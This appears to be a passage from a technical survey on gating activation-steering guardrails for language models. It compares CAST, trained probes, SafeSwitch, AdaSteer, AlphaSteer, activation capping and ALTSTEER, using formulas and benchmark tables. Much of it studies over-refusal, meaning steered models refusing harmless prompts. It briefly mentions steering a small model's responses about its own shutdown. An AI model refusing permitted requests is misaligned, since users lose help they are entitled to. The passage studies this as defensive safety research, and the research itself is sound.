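| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.60% | 45.60% | 22.00% |
| MMLU | 68.80% | 35.98% | 66.19% |
| GSM8K | 82.50% | 35.56% | 84.69% |

The gated version kept 27.57 of the 37.69 points gained on unsafe WildGuard prompts and removed nearly all of the side effects. Its $d'$ is about 2.4, well above the unsteered model's 1.8, because the classifier evaluates the prompt and the clamp does not. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the loss of the other 10 points to unsafe prompts that the classifier missed. If steering would have helped the caught and missed prompts equally, the classifier caught about 73% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones.

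It's unclear from these figures how much the steering adds. An operator with such a classifier could instead return a fixed refusal to every flagged prompt. By the same rough arithmetic, that would refuse about 89% of unsafe prompts and 11% of safe ones, close to what the gated steering achieved, without the risk of degrading the model's text. Steering does let the model write its own refusal, and a wrongly flagged prompt may still get an answer. O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only on borderline prompts, where the classifier is uncertain. That would be a more interesting use, but their experiment didn't test it because it used a plain yes-or-no signal.

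O'Brien and colleagues used the same classifier to switch the steering on and to grade the refusals on WildGuard. It is a version of Mistral 7B that the WildGuard team fine-tuned to recognize unsafe prompts, unsafe responses and refusals. The labels of safe and unsafe came from the dataset, so the classifier's decisions about prompts were not graded against its own labels. But any blind spot in it could affect both the steering and the score, and a classifier probably performs best on a test set from the team that built it. The XSTest results are a useful check because GPT-4o graded them, and they show the same pattern.

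The classifier may also count replies that aren't refusals. In the search for features, it scored the model as refusing 30% of safe prompts when the researchers clamped the philosophy feature. One sampled reply from that model answered a question about canceling a mobile subscription with remarks on Kant and the self. If the classifier counts such replies as refusals, some of the 68.36% scored as refusals at a clamp of 12 may also be off-topic answers. These are as useless to the user as refusals, but a builder would need to fix a different fault.

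### Later tests on other models

Joad and colleagues found the same indiscriminate refusal on three other chat models. They tested 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each. Under strong steering, Gemma-2-9B-it refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and at least 93% of the harmless ones with each of the 11 directions they used. Overall accuracy stayed close to 50%, as it would for a model that refused everything. Steering with SAE features gave similar results, except that features for refusing to assist with crimes did worse, making Llama refuse 98% of harmless prompts and only 59% of harmful ones. These rates don't apply to ordinary traffic, because the unsteered model already refused half of the harmless prompts by mistake, and the steering strengths were close to the point where the model refuses everything.

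In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, adding refusal directions affected Llama models the most, Qwen models moderately and Gemma models the least.

The closest attempt to repeat O'Brien's method had a less encouraging result. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Qwen3.5-4B-Base and tested it on 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks. Harmful responses fell from 90.3% to 65.0%, but mostly because broken output rose from 0.3% to 19.0%. Clear refusals fell from 3.7% to 2.3%. Counting only harmful responses would have made the method look successful. The test was a hard one, because Qwen3.5-4B-Base has no chat training and may have little refusal behavior to amplify, and because Ding and colleagues had revised the requests until this model usually complied. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by only two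 points, so the large loss of capability on Phi-3 Mini did not recur at their settings.

Ding and colleagues' own method suppresses features that support the harmful answer and strengthens features linked to refusal during the first part of the reply. When applied to every prompt, it raised clear refusals to 63.7%, but MMLU-Pro fell from 50.0% to 45.4%, and 26.4% of outputs changed in unintended ways by their measure of collateral effects. When they added a gate that turned the method on or off based on the prompt's activations, clear refusals were still at 62.7%, MMLU-Pro returned to 49.9%, and the share of outputs with unintended changes fell to 0.1%.

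## Choosing the condition that switches steering on

Always-on steering causes so many wrong refusals that a usable guardrail needs a condition for switching steering on. The best-known method for this is conditional activation steering (CAST), which Lee and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2025. CAST checks the activations of the model that is about to answer, so it needs no second model. An operator can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, or run a separate classifier on the text of the request.

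### How CAST scores a request

To make a condition vector $c$ for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues had the language model Mixtral 8x7B write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of the 45 categories in Sorry-Bench, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. They paired each prompt with a random instruction from Alpaca. Like the refusal vector, $c$ is the first principal component of the activations at each layer, but for $c$ the activations are averaged over the whole prompt.

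When a request arrives, CAST takes these steps:

1. The model processes the prompt, and the software reads the activation $h$ at one chosen layer.
2. The software computes the projection of $h$ onto $c$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$.
3. It takes the cosine similarity between $h$ and this projection as the score.
4. It compares the score with the threshold $\theta$.
5. If the request meets the condition, the software adds $\alpha v$ at the steered layers on every later pass, so the vector affects the whole answer. Otherwise the model runs unchanged.

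In symbols,

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s(h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}, \qquad s(h) = \cos\big(h, \mathrm{proj}_c(h)\big)$$

At some layers the condition is $s(h) < \theta$ instead.

The score has a simpler form. Since $\mathrm{proj}_c(h) = \frac{h \cdot c}{c \cdot c}\,c$, its length is $|h \cdot c| / \|c\|$, and its dot product with $h$ is $(h \cdot c)^2 / \|c\|^2$. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

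$$s(h) = \frac{(h \cdot c)^2 / \|c\|^2}{\|h\| \cdot |h \cdot c| / \|c\|} = \frac{|h \cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|} = |\cos(h, c)|$$

The score is the absolute value of the cosine between $h$ and $c$. If $c = (1,0,0)$, the activation $h = (3,4,0)$ has length 5 and projection $(3,0,0)$ onto $c$, so it scores $9/(5 \times 3) = 0.6$. The activation $(-3,4,0)$ has projection $(-3,0,0)$ and also scores 0.6, although it points the opposite way along $c$.

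Ignoring the sign is convenient because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and $c$ and $-c$ then give the same score. But it can also hide a difference between harmless and harmful prompts. Suppose that $c = (1,0)$, a typical harmless prompt has the activation $(2,10)$ and a typical harmful one has $(1,10)$. Their scores are about 0.20 and 0.10, so the gate should steer when the score is low. If the first coordinate of every activation were 3 lower, the two scores would swap, and the gate should steer when the score is high. If it were 1.5 lower, the activations would be $(0.5,10)$ and $(-0.5,10)$. Both would score about 0.05, and no threshold could separate them, although they would be as far apart as before.

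Real activations can have such an offset. Lee and colleagues subtract the mean when they extract $c$, but compute the score from the raw activation. This is probably why steering should switch on when the score is above $\theta$ for some layers and models and below it for others.

In practice, they apply the function tanh to each number in the projection before taking the cosine, which they say makes the behavior more predictable. Tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged (0.1 becomes 0.0997) and keeps large ones between −1 and 1, so a few very large entries cannot dominate. The score no longer exactly equals the absolute cosine, but it stays close when the entries are small. In the three-number example, tanh doesn't change the score because it shortens $(3,0,0)$ without changing its direction.

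### Fitting the layer, threshold and comparison

Lee and colleagues find the remaining settings by grid search. They record the score of every fitting prompt at each candidate layer, then try each combination of layer, threshold and comparison. For each one they compute the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that the gate flags, $FP$ the number of harmless prompts it flags and $FN$ the number of harmful prompts it misses. They keep the combination with the highest F1. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose layer 7 and a score below 0.048. That number is less tiny than it looks, since two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

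(Their code contains a trap for builders. Its comparison setting describes the threshold, not the score, so "smaller" means that steering starts when the score is above $\theta$.)

With Hermes 2 Pro, raising the threshold $\theta$ would make the gate flag more requests, both harmful and harmless, and lowering it would make the gate flag fewer. The opposite is true for a gate that flags high scores. Reversing the comparison makes the gate flag exactly the requests it previously didn't, which is how CAST can confine a model to one topic.

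Lee and colleagues did not explore these adjustments further, but *ALTSTEER* tests several values of $\theta$ for a different gate. This gate's score is the cosine between the activation at the prompt's last token and the refusal vector, averaged over all layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the default $\theta = 0$, the gate flagged 76.5% of harmful inputs, and 95.9% of the inputs it flagged were harmful. At $\theta = 0.1$, it flagged 67.4% of harmful inputs and no harmless ones. An increase of the same size had a much larger effect on Qwen2.5 7B, where raising $\theta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the share of harmful inputs flagged from 59.3% to 1.0%, making the gate nearly useless.

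The layer matters as much. When *ALTSTEER*'s gate used a single layer of Qwen2.5 instead of the average, it flagged practically every input.

This gate would also be a poor way to add refusals, because it flags requests the model already tends to refuse. *ALTSTEER* uses it instead to make refusals more helpful, and refusal rates on harmful prompts hardly changed.

F1 itself is a questionable target for a guardrail. Lee and colleagues fit the gate on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. On such a set, a gate that flags 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.95, while one that flags 80% and 0.5% has an F1 of about 0.89. The search would therefore choose the first gate, but the second may well be better where most requests are harmless, because it flags only a tenth as many of them. An alternative is to fix an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 1%, and choose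 the settings that catch the most harmful prompts within it.

### CAST's results on harmful and harmless prompts

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 harmless instructions from Alpaca, none of which they had used for fitting. Each cell below lists the refusal rates without steering, with always-on steering and with CAST.

| Model | Gate | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
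|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | layer 8, above 0.031 | 45.8%, 100%, 90.7% | 0%, 96.4%, 2.2% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | layer 7, above 0.139 | 80.7%, 84.4%, 86.7% | 3.0%, 80.6%, 3.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | layer 7, below 0.048 | 19.3%, 98.0%, 83.3% | 1.0%, 91.8%, 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | layer 8, below 0.065 | 25.8%, 99.1%, 83.3% | 2.4%, 98.6%, 3.0% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | layer 8, below 0.040 | 53.1%, 93.3%, 86.2% | 5.2%, 89.6%, 6.0% |
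| Zephyr Beta 7B | layer 2, above 0.558 | 35.8%, 99.3%, 88.2% | 0.2%, 94.8%, 6.8% |
| Danube 3 Chat 4B | layer 15, above 0.050 | 46.2%, 77.1%, 69.8% | 0.6%, 46.0%, 1.8% |

CAST kept most of the added refusals and removed nearly all of the over-refusals, but its settings do not follow a simple rule. Lee and colleagues say they searched only the first half of the layers, yet the gate for Danube is at layer 15 of 24. Zephyr's threshold is 18 times that of the smaller Qwen model. Lee and colleagues warn that no range of thresholds suits every model, so a builder has to look at the scores before choosing a range to search.

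The gate's own errors can be estimated in the same way as those of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier. If steering works equally well on flagged and missed prompts, the share of harmful prompts that the gate flags is

$$\frac{\text{rate with CAST} - \text{rate without steering}}{\text{rate with always-on steering} - \text{rate without steering}}$$

For Hermes 2 Pro this is $(83.3 - 19.3)/(98.0 - 19.3)$, or about 81%. The same calculation for harmless prompts gives about 1.5%. In the six smaller models, the gates flagged an estimated 76% to 83% of harmful prompts and 0.6% to 7% of harmless ones. The formula does not work for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which refused ten more harmful prompts with CAST than with always-on steering. Danube's low final refusal rate is due at least as much to its refusal vector as to its gate, since the rate was only 77.1% even with the vector always on.

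For comparison, Lee and colleagues ran two models with extensive safety training on the same prompts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, while Llama 2 Chat 13B refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought several weaker models into this range. But the comparison favors CAST, because the researchers fitted its condition vector to the categories in the test, while Meta trained the Llama models on its own definition of harm.

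The same problem affects the main result. Mixtral generated the fitting prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and the harmful test prompts also come from Sorry-Bench. There are 4,050 fitting prompts, which would be consistent with nine variations of each of 450 test prompts. If so, the gate was fitted on close variations of every harmful test prompt.

The harmless prompts are a more serious weakness. They come from Alpaca for both fitting and testing, and few are borderline. One pair in the fitting data contrasts a request for a misogynistic insult with a question about which continent Tunisia is in. The two differ in topic, tone and type of task as well as harmfulness. A gate could separate such pairs by recognizing Alpaca-style instructions, and the test would not reveal it. More data of the same kind would not help, and Lee and colleagues found that performance soon stopped improving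 as they added examples. The test measures how well CAST leaves ordinary instructions alone, but not how it handles a question about how to kill a mosquito or harmless text unlike anything in Alpaca. When *ALTSTEER* fitted the gate by the same search on Llama 3.1, the gate flagged many harmless mathematics problems.

### Trained probes

The usual probe is a formula with one weight for each number in the activation:

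$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for harmful examples and low for harmless ones. A probe needs about as little compute as CAST's score, and it avoids two of the weaknesses above because it keeps the sign of $w \cdot h$ and uses the constant $b$ to correct for an offset. It is also trained to separate the labels, whereas a principal component follows the largest variation. A probe can still learn the wrong distinction.

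In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a standard classifier, or probe, on the activation at the last token and last layer of seven models, from 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on other datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on harmful prompts from BeaverTails and harmless ones from Alpaca scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from those two datasets, but recognized only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. Probes on larger models did no better. With Llama 3.1 70B and a different training set, the probe recognized fewer than 1% of the harmful prompts in either HarmBench or AdvBench.

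They then tested what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, so those tests hardly required an understanding of harm. They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama 3.1 8B still flagged about 79% of the harmless versions of AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o reworded these harmless prompts with a different structure, the probe correctly classified 96% of them. The probes also reacted to individual words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe but alarming-sounding prompts.

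Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. That is certainly true of probes trained as theirs were, but the training data made it likely. When all the harmless training prompts come from Alpaca, nothing in training discourages a probe from relying on sentence structures or vocabulary that happen to go with harmful prompts. The experiments therefore do not show that activations lack better information about harmfulness.

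Results look better when probes are trained on many datasets. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 benchmarks and always tested on one left out of training. They measured AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, where 50% is chance. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached about 80% on two of the harder datasets, and probes on Qwen3.5 9B averaged near 95%. These figures are not directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' accuracies, because AUC does not depend on a threshold. A probe that ranks prompts well can still misclassify them if its threshold does not suit the new data.

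David and Fomin also found a simple improvement. After the user's message, they add a short instruction asking the model to classify the input, read the activation at the end of that instruction, and then discard the instruction so that it cannot affect the answer. This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but by only 0.6 on Qwen. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign". An instruction to read the message carefully did not help on average, and on one dataset it cut Llama's AUC from 83% to 63%, so the wording needs testing too.

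A probe that ranks inputs well can still miss many targets at a strict threshold. David and Fomin place their probes in the same range as those of McKenzie and colleagues (2025), which caught 43% of their targets at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best language-model monitor in that study caught about 55%.

### A probe that also predicts compliance

A gate for refusal steering need not flag every harmful request, since the model will refuse some of them anyway. Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built this idea into a system called SafeSwitch. One probe estimates the probability that the request is harmful, and another the probability that the model will comply. The gate multiplies them:

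$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = p_{\text{harmful request}} \times p_{\text{compliance}}$$

Steering switches on when the probability that a request is harmful, multiplied by the probability that the model will answer it, exceeds 0.5. A request that is 90% likely to be harmful but only 30% likely to get an answer scores 0.27, so steering stays off and the model's own refusal stands. This two-part gate beat a single probe that predicted unsafe answers directly by at least 4 points of F1. Each probe is a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and fewer than a million parameters.

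What the gate switches on is not a steering vector but a set of trained changes to the model's last layer, which make refusals more likely. The gate would work just as well with a steering vector, and its results are useful here because Han and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that look harmful. For Llama 3.1 8B, they report:

| Measure | Original model | Always on | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
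| Harmful Sorry-Bench requests answered | 58.1% | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Borderline harmless requests answered | 73.5% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (general knowledge) | 68.1% | 66.9% | 68.1% |

The gate made no measurable difference on trivia questions. On borderline requests, the gated version lost 11 points, compared with 37 for the always-on version, which suggests that the gate flagged about 30% of those requests. The loss on the three other main models was between 9 and 23.5 points. Testing only on trivia questions would not have revealed this problem. *ALTSTEER* found the same weakness on XSTest, where SafeSwitch reduced the share of safe prompts answered from 93.6% to 78.8% on Llama 3.1 and from 96.8% to 74.4% on Qwen2.5. The gain on harmful requests may be somewhat inflated because the probes' training data also came from Sorry-Bench.

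The false alarms may come from how Han and colleagues made their harmless examples. They had GPT-4 rewrite each harmful prompt as a safe one with the same structure. For example, a request for household cleaners to poison a neighbor's dog became a request for homemade desserts to serve at a friend's party. This should stop the probe from relying on sentence structure, but it also removes words like "poison", so the probe can still learn to associate such words with danger. The false alarms, which include "How do I kill a mosquito in my room?" and a question about bombing an enemy base in a video game, fit this explanation. A builder could add XSTest-style prompts to the harmless training data, but would then need other borderline prompts for the test.

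The gate's misses, by contrast, were requests on subjects it did not treat as sensitive, such as promoting a religion, and a harmful request among harmless ones.

### Separate classifiers and the choice between gates

An external classifier separates detection from steering, so a builder can test and replace each one independently. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first checks whether the input concerns shutting the model down, and the system can apply steering only if it does.

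The main drawback of using a classifier is the computation it needs. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier had 7 billion parameters, more than the model it guarded. The error rates below are all rough estimates from refusal rates.

| Gate | Extra work per request | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST (Lee and colleagues) | One cosine at one layer | About 17–24%, Sorry-Bench | About 1–7%, Alpaca |
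| SafeSwitch on Llama 3.1 8B (Han and colleagues) | Two small networks | About 8%, Sorry-Bench | About 30%, borderline requests |
| 7B classifier (O'Brien and colleagues) | A full pass through a second model | About 27%, WildGuard | About 5%, WildGuard; 2%, XSTest |

The rows come from different models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the gates. In particular, CAST's low false-alarm rate was measured on much easier prompts than SafeSwitch's. The external classifier has the best results on harmless requests that look dangerous, probably because a whole language model trained on varied safety data learns more than a small probe trained on one benchmark.

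An operator who already runs a safety classifier can use it as the gate with no extra compute. Otherwise, a probe trained on several datasets is a sensible first choice, since it needs barely more compute than a condition vector and makes better use of the labels. A condition vector requires the least training, but its threshold, layer and comparison all need fitting, and it can only separate classes that lie at different angles to $c$.

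### Checking once or during the answer

CAST checks the condition only on the model's first pass, when it processes the prompt, and the decision holds for the entire answer. This adds almost no computation and prevents the guardrail from switching on and off mid-sentence. But CAST cannot correct a wrong decision partway through the answer, or turn steering on if a harmless-looking prompt leads to a harmful answer.

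SafeSwitch waits until the model has generated three tokens before deciding whether to steer. Han and colleagues found that its probe for harmful requests works best on the prompt alone, because the answer's tokens only add noise, while its probe for compliance improves once the answer has begun. Reading the first probe early and the second later raised F1 on Llama 3.1 8B from above 85% to above 90%. Waiting for five tokens brought little or no further gain. A service that streams its answers would have to hold back the first three tokens or let the refusal begin after them.

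Earlier messages can also affect the check. *ALTSTEER* placed a harmless question on a related subject, and the model's reply, before each of 200 harmful requests. Its gate then flagged 89.5% of the requests, down from 93.0%. The drop is small, but the test included only one earlier exchange and doesn't show what happens in longer conversations.

The software can also repeat the check at every token. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, use CAST in this form:

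$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\, v$$

where $h_t$ is the activation at step $t$ and the gate $g$ is again 0 or 1. They compare it with DSAS, a method in which a probe sets $g$ anywhere between 0 and 1. Repeated checks suit problems that appear in the answer and not in the request, such as a toxic continuation of an innocent sentence.

Checking at every token also gives the gate many more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly switched on at 0.1% of tokens, independently each time, then $1 - 0.999^{300}$, or about 26%, of harmless 300-token answers would be steered at least once. Errors at neighboring tokens tend to occur together, so the true share would be lower, and steering at a single token may do no visible harm. Still, a threshold fitted on whole prompts is unlikely to be right for single tokens, because an average over a prompt varies less than the activation at any one token. A builder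 who checks during generation should refit the threshold on activations from generated text.

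## Adjusting the strength to each input

With a yes-or-no gate such as CAST's, a request that barely passes the threshold gets the same push as a blatantly harmful one. A tiny change in its score can turn a normal answer into a refusal. Several newer methods calculate the strength from the activation instead:

$$h' = h + \alpha(h)\,v$$

A yes-or-no gate is the special case in which $\alpha(h)$ is either 0 or one fixed value. The graded methods differ mainly in the function they use for $\alpha(h)$ and the examples they need to fit it.

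### AdaSteer: a strength from two positions

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, set the strength from two measurements of the prompt. Both start from $\mu$, the average activation of harmful prompts that the model answers. The refusal vector $v$ runs from $\mu$ to the average for harmful prompts that the model refuses. A second direction, $u$, runs from $\mu$ to the average for harmless prompts that the model answers. (Zhao and colleagues call $u$ the harmfulness direction, although it points toward harmless prompts.) The prompt's position along each direction sets a strength through a straight line:

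$$\alpha_v = w_v\,(h-\mu)\cdot v + b_v, \qquad \alpha_u = w_u\,(h-\mu)\cdot u + b_u$$

The first strength multiplies $v$. The second multiplies a vector meant to encourage an answer, which is $u$ projected onto $v$. By their formula this vector equals $(v \cdot u)\,v$, so it lies along $v$ as well, and the two pushes combine into one:

$$h' = h + (\alpha_v + k\,\alpha_u)\,v, \qquad k = v \cdot u$$

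The number $k$ is also the average position along $v$ of the harmless fitting prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, harmless test prompts averaged between −41 and −51 along $v$, so $k$ is almost certainly negative and $\alpha_u$ works against refusal. AdaSteer calculates both strengths once, from the prompt, and then applies them at every layer and token.

AdaSteer also steers harmless requests. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, $\alpha_v$ averaged 0.09 and $\alpha_u$ averaged 0.22, so AdaSteer pushes these requests toward refusal and then offsets the push. Without the offset, Llama answered 74.4% of borderline harmless requests instead of 97.8%.

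The published averages for $\alpha_u$ on Llama roughly follow the line $0.17 + 0.008\,(h-\mu)\cdot u$. The constant 0.17 works much like a threshold, since raising it would make the model more willing to answer every input.

To fit the line for $\alpha_v$, Zhao and colleagues steered harmful prompts the model had answered and recorded the strength at which it began to refuse each one. For $\alpha_u$, they used wrongly refused prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and recorded the strength at which the model answered. They then adjusted both lines by grid search, using a small set of attack prompts.

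Their results on harmless requests are good. The middle column shows the average score on XSTest and OKTest, another over-refusal test. In the last column, 50% means a judge rated the steered replies as highly as the unsteered ones.

| Model | Borderline harmless requests answered, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.4%, 97.9% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.0%, 91.1% | 48.4% |
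| Gemma 2 9B | 86.3%, 92.8% | 48.3% |

None of these tests includes mathematics. When *ALTSTEER* reran AdaSteer on Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 7.4% on GSM8K and from 47.2% to 13.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The XSTest and AlpacaEval scores did not reflect this drop and were close to those Zhao and colleagues reported. On Llama, accuracy fell by less than three points on both GSM8K and MATH.

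The choice of harmless examples may explain the collapse. OR-Bench prompts resemble those in XSTest, and on Llama XSTest prompts averaged 18 along $u$, while ordinary AlpacaEval instructions averaged only 6. The direction $u$ therefore seems to point partly toward harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the fitting data don't determine where a mathematics problem will fall along it. A poor reimplementation could also have caused the collapse, and the accuracy figures don't distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

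### AlphaSteer: ignoring the directions that harmless prompts use

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, try to protect harmless prompts by construction. They multiply the activation by a learned matrix $\Delta$ and add the result:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Delta h$$

The matrix should satisfy $\Delta h = 0$ for harmless activations and $\Delta h \approx v$ for harmful ones. Fitting it takes three steps at each layer:

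1. Collect harmless activations as the columns of a matrix $H_b$, and compute the eigenvectors of $H_b H_b^{\top}$. A small eigenvalue marks a direction along which harmless activations barely extend.
2. Keep the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues and build the matrix $P$, which deletes everything outside those directions.
3. Set $\Delta = \tilde{\Delta}P$ and choose $\tilde{\Delta}$ by regularized least squares, so that $\tilde{\Delta}Ph$ comes close to $v$ for harmful prompts.

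If the eigenvalues in step 2 are exactly zero, the directions span the null space of the harmless data, and $Ph = 0$ for every harmless activation used in the fit.

The matrix is simpler than it looks. Every harmful prompt has the same target $v$, so the least-squares solution always has the form $\Delta = v\,w^{\top}$, where $w$ is a single list of numbers. The method therefore amounts to

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,v$$

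Two lists of numbers, each as long as an activation, can replace the whole matrix. The formula also shows that AlphaSteer is a linear probe whose output directly sets the steering strength.

Two dimensions are enough to show how the constraint works and how it fails. Suppose the harmless fitting prompts have activations $(3,0)$ and $(5,0)$, both along $(1,0)$. A map that ignores the first coordinate leaves them alone. Let the refusal vector be $v = (-1,2)$ and the one harmful fitting prompt be $(4,2)$. Then $w = (0, 0.5)$ gives the harmful prompt a strength of exactly 1, and with $\alpha = 1$:

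| Prompt | Activation | $w \cdot h$ | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the fit | $(3,0)$ | 0 | $(3,0)$ |
| Harmful, in the fit | $(4,2)$ | 1 | $(3,4)$ |
| Harmful, new | $(6,1)$ | 0.5 | $(5.5,2)$ |
| Harmless, new | $(5,2)$ | 1 | $(4,4)$ |

The guarantee fails for the last prompt. The prompt is harmless, but its second coordinate differs from that of every harmless prompt in the fit, so it gets the full refusal vector. A harmless prompt at $(5,-2)$ would get $-v$, which pushes the model away from refusal.

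Adding $(5,2)$ to the harmless data does not stop it from being steered. The eigenvalues become about 60.8 and 2.2, so harmless activations now have a component in every direction. If the builder treats the smaller eigenvalue as zero and refits without regularization, the strength for $(5,2)$ only falls to 0.86, while $(3,0)$ and $(5,0)$ now get −0.41 and −0.68. A real model has thousands of dimensions and much more room, but the same compromise arises. Sheng and colleagues typically treat the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero, which makes the protection approximate even for the prompts in the fit.

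They fitted the constraint on 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, 4,000 from CoCoNot (a dataset about when models should decline) and 900 from the MATH training set. They used 2,000 harmful prompts to set the refusal output. The builder also has to choose the layers, the share of eigenvalues, the regularization and $\alpha$, which ranged from 0.14 to 0.5. The fit took 90 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B. Each pair below gives the results before and after steering.

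| Model | XSTest answered | AlpacaEval win rate | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.4%, 91.2% | 48.1% | 45%, 46% | 81%, 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 97.2%, 95.6% | 48.1% | 67%, 65% | 96%, 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.0%, 79.2% | 48.5% | 44%, 43% | 79%, 79% |

Always-on steering with the same refusal vector cut the share of XSTest prompts answered to 4% on Llama, so the learned strength clearly makes a large difference. Each mathematics score comes from only 100 questions, so changes of a few points mean little. The scores also don't measure performance on unfamiliar subjects, because the harmless fitting data included MATH problems. CAST scored zero on both mathematics tests in the same comparison, but a fairer test would have fitted its gate on mathematics problems too.

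### Activation capping: steering only outside the normal range

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, steer only when the activation's projection on one axis falls below a set level, the cap $\tau$:

$$h' = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

If $v$ has length 1, this is the same as adding $v$ with strength $\alpha(h) = \max(\tau - h \cdot v,\, 0)$. For example, with $v = (1,0)$ and $\tau = 2$, the activation $(3,1)$ stays the same, while $(0.5,1)$ moves to $(2,1)$. Affine steering would give both activations the same component along $v$.

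The axis measures persona rather than refusal. To compute it, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average activation of the model's ordinary assistant persona. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end in emotional conversations and in discussions of their own nature. Harmful answers became more common as models moved away from that end, but distance along the axis is only a rough guide to harm. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers.

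Capping therefore suits a model that drifts from its assistant persona in a long conversation. It works poorly for making the model refuse a class of requests, because steering toward that persona mostly produced harmless answers and only slightly more refusals.

To set the caps, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 responses and compared the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th worked best, applied at layers 46–53 of 64 in Qwen 3 32B and 56–71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The 25th percentile is close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. If the projections spread evenly around that average, about half of ordinary responses fall below the cap and get a small push, so the phrase "outside the normal range" overstates how unusual the affected responses are.

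The chosen settings did not reduce performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the settings, so the result is somewhat optimistic. They did not test over-refusal or fiction writing. Of the two, fiction writing seems more likely to suffer, because requests for a distinctive authorial voice also moved models away from the assistant end.

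*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that caps calibrated on English do not transfer to other languages. If a model's ordinary replies in some language lie below the English cap, capping will steer them unnecessarily.

### ALTSTEER: changing the strength during the answer

*ALTSTEER* keeps a yes-or-no gate based on the cosine with the refusal vector, but varies the strength over the course of the answer.

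To justify this gate, *ALTSTEER* compares three gating signals on Llama 3.1 8B, using kinds of prompts that were not used to build them. CAST's condition produced the false alarms on mathematics described above, while Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with typical harmful and harmless ones, missed many harmful prompts. The refusal signal separated harmful from harmless prompts more consistently. But the harmless prompts were all mathematics problems, which a chat model has little reason to refuse, so the comparison favors a signal based on refusal.

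Once the gate opens, the method uses two vectors. The refusal vector $v$ makes the model decline, and an alternative vector $a$ makes it explain why and suggest something safe. To make $a$, the researchers asked the model to refuse the same harmful prompts in two styles, with and without an explanation and a safe suggestion. They took the difference between the average activations and removed the part along $v$. At step $i$ of an answer of at most $T = 512$ tokens, the strengths are

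$$\alpha_v(i) = \alpha_v(0)\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \alpha_a(i) = \alpha_a(0)\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

On Llama, the first steering strength falls from 1.5 to 0.75 by token 128 and would reach 0 at the end of a full-length answer. Over the same span, the second rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and would reach 2.0.

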